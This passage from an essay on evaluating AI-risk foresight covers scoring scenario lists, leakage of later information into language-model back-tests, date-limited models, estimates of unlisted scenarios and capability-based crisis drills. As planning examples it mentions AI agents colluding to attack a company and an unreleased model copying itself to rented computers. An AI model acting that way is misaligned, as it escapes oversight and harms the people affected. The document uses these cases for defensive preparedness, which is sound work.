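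Lead time also needs a baseline. If events are spread evenly over three years, any list that correctly anticipates some of them will have an average lead time of about 18 months, regardless of how the team chose its scenarios. Planners need to know whether the lead time was longer than the time it takes to prepare.

If the team gave probabilities, graders can also calculate

skill = 1 − (team's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

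On the scale from 0 to 1, giving all 40 scenarios a probability of 25% would score 0.1875 if 10 of them happened. A team that scored 0.15 would have a skill of 20%. This skill figure measures how well the team judged its own scenarios, but not its ability to think of them.

### Back-tests and how the answer gets in

Three years is a long time to wait for a result about AI, and a back-test is much quicker. Evaluators run a method on information from before a past date and compare its output with what followed. The danger is that whoever runs the method already knows the outcome, as Polyscene's designers did when they chose its six countries.

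People can't forget what happened, so the safest back-test of human foresight uses only lists written at the time. The wording of a request can also reveal the answer. In a back-test, asking a model "Could AI agents from separate tests join forces to attack an outside company?" supplies the part that was hard to imagine. A fair request would be open, such as "List 40 ways in which AI could cause serious harm in the next two years", and would use the same wording for every starting date.

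Language models tested on past events can learn the outcome from the web or from their training data. Evaluators usually try to block the web route by limiting searches to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were known. With Google's date filter, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and searches for 41% returned a page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

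Later information leaked into the results in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 stayed in the results although its owners had kept adding launches. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and showed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

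El Lahib and colleagues then gave documents to an AI model for 93 questions. With clean documents, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With strongly leaking documents, it was 0.11. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so leaks would have a smaller average effect on an ordinary set of questions. But a researcher who didn't know about the leaks would have concluded that the model was a good forecaster.

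Newer search services have the same fault. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested three providers' date filters, and all of them let later information through. One provider did not date its results, and another let through the 61% of its results that had no date. Using filtered results from these two providers, a Gemini model beat both the prediction market and every model that used evidence collected before the outcome. *ForecastGym*'s remedy is to save the evidence before anyone knows the answer, so a good back-test for 2028 has to begin now.

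Evaluators who need to test older events can combine several defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: filter the search by date, have an AI model read each result for later information, restrict data tools to the period before the cutoff, and block the websites that announce the answers. This helps a lot but not completely. In *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, an audit of 10,000 filtered search results found that 137 still leaked, or 1.37%. If a model reads 50 results for each question and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

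1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁵⁰ = 0.50.

In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so fewer than half would be affected, but even a low rate of leaks per page can spoil many questions.

### What the model remembers

Blocking web access doesn't remove later information from a model's training data. Researchers often just tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, broke three models' reasoning into separate claims and estimated how much each claim had influenced the forecast. With only the instruction, 1% to 5% of the influential reasoning relied on later information. Adding date-filtered search raised this to between 5% and 13%. A second pass that checked the date of every claim and removed those relying on later information cut that leakage by 83–89%, with only a slight loss of forecast accuracy.

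Those averages look reassuring, but they can mislead anyone who is testing for surprises. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the forecast:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the strength of the memory. Suppose a model's honest forecast for an event was 20%, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.8², or 0.64. A half-strength memory would raise the forecast to 60% and cut the score to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. If the honest forecast had been 90%, the score would already have been only 0.01, and memory could hardly improve it.

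Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising events that the training data covered well. Someone back-testing a search for neglected scenarios would want to include these events. For example, a model that identifies the COVID-19 pandemic as a scenario from 2018 documents may have needed only a slight trace of it from its training data.

The usual check for memorised answers is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training had ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, because they knew more about the period close to their training. People usually take this pattern as a sign of memorisation.

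Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the exact date when training data ends, since without leaks a model's knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with one whose training ended earlier, before any of the outcomes. Both checks detected leaks that the researchers had planted in models, but they could miss small leaks, and they rely on assumptions about how a model's knowledge would change over time without leaks.

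Leakage isn't always serious. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found that it made only a modest difference to predictions of stock returns from news, and noted that the effect depends on the model and the task.

### Models that stop at a date

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text up to its cutoff year. Someone could ask the 2021 model for AI scenarios and compare them with what happened over the next five years. But each model has only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far too few to expect good scenarios.

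Other researchers have used much older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scanned books. Later events were more surprising to the model than earlier ones. A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Talkie's developers report in *Introducing talkie* that events after the model's cutoff are more surprising to it, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that the surprise then levels off.

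Even Talkie has some knowledge from after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues note that it can name the American president of 1936. It is also weak by current standards, scoring 56% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a small modern model of 4 billion parameters. If it fails to predict the atomic bomb, the cause may be the model, the old text or the method of asking. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound.

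The most useful back-test for AI scenarios may be one that covers a short period. Evaluators could take a strong model whose training ended in early 2026, give it only documents archived by then, and ask what might go wrong by the end of the year. Checking whether its answer included the Hugging Face attack would be a fair test, although one good or bad answer would prove little.

### Estimating what nobody listed

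Neither a live test nor a back-test can show today how many scenarios are missing from a list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then estimate the total from the share of the next catch that has marks. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many faults their reviewers missed.

Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and another, working separately, finds 30. Twelve are on both lists. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the scenarios there are, the total is

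40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different scenarios, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither team found. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone makes this estimate rough, and a 95% confidence interval for the total number of scenarios runs from about 65 to 130.

The estimate is too low when the teams think alike. If both teams read the same blogs and consult the same experts, they may share 20 scenarios instead of 12. The formula then gives a total of 60. The teams have found 50, so they conclude that only 10 are missing.

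The estimate is too low even for independent teams if some scenarios are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 200 scenarios, 50 obvious and 150 obscure. The first team finds 30 obvious and 10 obscure ones, and the second finds 20 and 10. On average, they will share 12 obvious scenarios (30 × 20 ÷ 50) and 0.7 obscure ones (10 × 10 ÷ 150). The formula then gives a total of about 95, less than half the true number, and almost all of the shortfall is in obscure scenarios. Since neglected scenarios are likely to be among the obscure ones, the result is safer to read as a minimum.

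Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. A group of bankers and a group of biologists might share only 6 scenarios, which would suggest a total of 200. The result also depends on who decides that two scenarios are the same. A generous judge will find more matches, which lowers the estimate of how many scenarios are missing, so the matching rules have to be set before anyone compares the lists.

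With a larger panel, organisers can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. Suppose panellists make 200 nominations, many of them repeats, and 30 scenarios have been named exactly once. Then

chance that the next nomination is new ≈ 30 ÷ 200 = 15%.

Of the 200 nominations, 30 name a scenario that nobody else named. If we picked one nomination at random and treated it as the next to arrive, it would have a 15% chance of naming a new scenario. At that rate, the organisers can expect about three new scenarios from the next 20 nominations and can judge whether those are worth another round of interviews.

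The 15% describes the next nomination from the same kind of panel. It does not measure the share of all scenarios that are missing, which could be far larger if hundreds of them are each very unlikely to occur to anyone, or the chance that the next real crisis will be one that nobody listed. If panellists copy each other, few scenarios will be named only once, so the estimate will fall towards zero even though the panel has learned nothing. Organisers should therefore collect nominations privately, before any discussion.

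### Objections to keeping score

Scenario planners often object that scenarios are not predictions. This is a strong argument against judging scenarios by their precision. If a team writes four mutually exclusive futures, at most one can happen, so its precision can never exceed 25%. Firetail makes a similar point about weak signals, but also gives the best reason for checking them anyway, which is that foresight is otherwise "a trade with no feedback". Checking is hard when forecasts weren't recorded in advance. The old reports Firetail checked contained none, so the consultants reconstructed what they had expected and then graded themselves.

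The objection is much weaker when applied to sensitivity. Planners say that scenarios widen the range of futures people consider, and researchers can check whether what happened fell within that range. A better test would be an experiment that research on scenario workshops lacks. Researchers could randomly assign 60 planning teams to either a scenario workshop or an ordinary discussion of the same length, then ask each team to list the 20 developments it would prepare for. Three years later, they would count how many surprises on a separately compiled list each group had named.

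Another objection is that a warning will look like a false alarm if people heed it. Making the forecasts conditional partly addresses this. A team might forecast a 20% chance of an attack by test agents if developers change nothing and a 5% chance if they isolate their tests. Graders would later establish which condition held and score only the forecast for that condition. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a different reason, which is that officials need to know how a decision would change the odds. The method still can't prove that isolation prevented an attack, because developers who isolate their tests may also be more careful in other ways.

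The team should also keep a log of who acted on each scenario and when, and graders should look for early stages of the event as well as the event itself. Ten blocked attempts at an attack are good evidence that the threat was real. If there were no attempts, nobody can tell whether the defences deterred attackers or there was never a threat.

In principle, an experiment could settle this too. The team could show officials a random half of its 40 scenarios and seal the rest. But if a quarter of the sealed scenarios happened and warnings halved that rate, the expected result would be 5 events among the sealed scenarios and 2 or 3 among those shown, a difference that chance could easily produce. Withholding a warning about a possible catastrophe would also be indefensible.

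Forecasts can also bring about what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as a target. A scenario could likewise be counted as a hit because developers read it as a plan, so the log should record that kind of influence as well.

### Testing capabilities instead

Governments could avoid some of these problems by testing how well they would respond to AI crises. Mengesha and colleagues propose considering a wide range of crises and identifying the abilities that many of them would require. Defence and emergency planners already do this for other threats.

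Their library has 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, so that their own favourite stories don't dominate. For cyberattacks, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether a person approves its actions. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use.

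For each capability in each scenario, raters ask whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. For example, it could favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or count only those that would decide the outcome.

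In the pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions ranked at or near the top under most rules. But it met the strictest test of effectiveness in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model did so in 32%. If most rules give similar rankings, a government could start preparing before anyone agrees on probabilities. But the pilot was small, with at most two ratings for each capability it covered. The full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, and several experts would have to rate each one. Ranking without probabilities also still takes judgement, because the choice of scenarios can skew the list, as terrorism scenarios did in American emergency planning.

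Several parts of this approach can be measured without waiting for a crisis. Two panels could rate the same cells separately to see how far they agree. Officials could also run the scenarios as drills. One of Mengesha and colleagues' examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. A drill could record how many hours pass before someone detects the copy, an agency takes charge and someone with the legal power orders the computers shut down. Britain could run such tests as part of its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and included a red team for the first time.

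Planners also need to test the list of capabilities on scenarios they did not use to produce it. Suppose they choose ten capabilities that would be enough to handle 24 of the 28 crises in the library. A second team, which has not seen the library, then writes 28 new crises. If the same ten capabilities are enough for 23 of the new crises, the plan probably extends to many situations that nobody has described. If they are enough for only 14, the planners have prepared mainly for the scenarios in their library. The second team has to come from a different circle of people, for the same reason as in the estimates of missing scenarios.

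After a real incident, investigators could list the capabilities responders needed and count how many were on the government's list and in working order. They should also check what share of the gaps found in drills were closed within a year. Exercise Alice showed that a drill can identify the right measures and still change very little if nobody is responsible for carrying them out.
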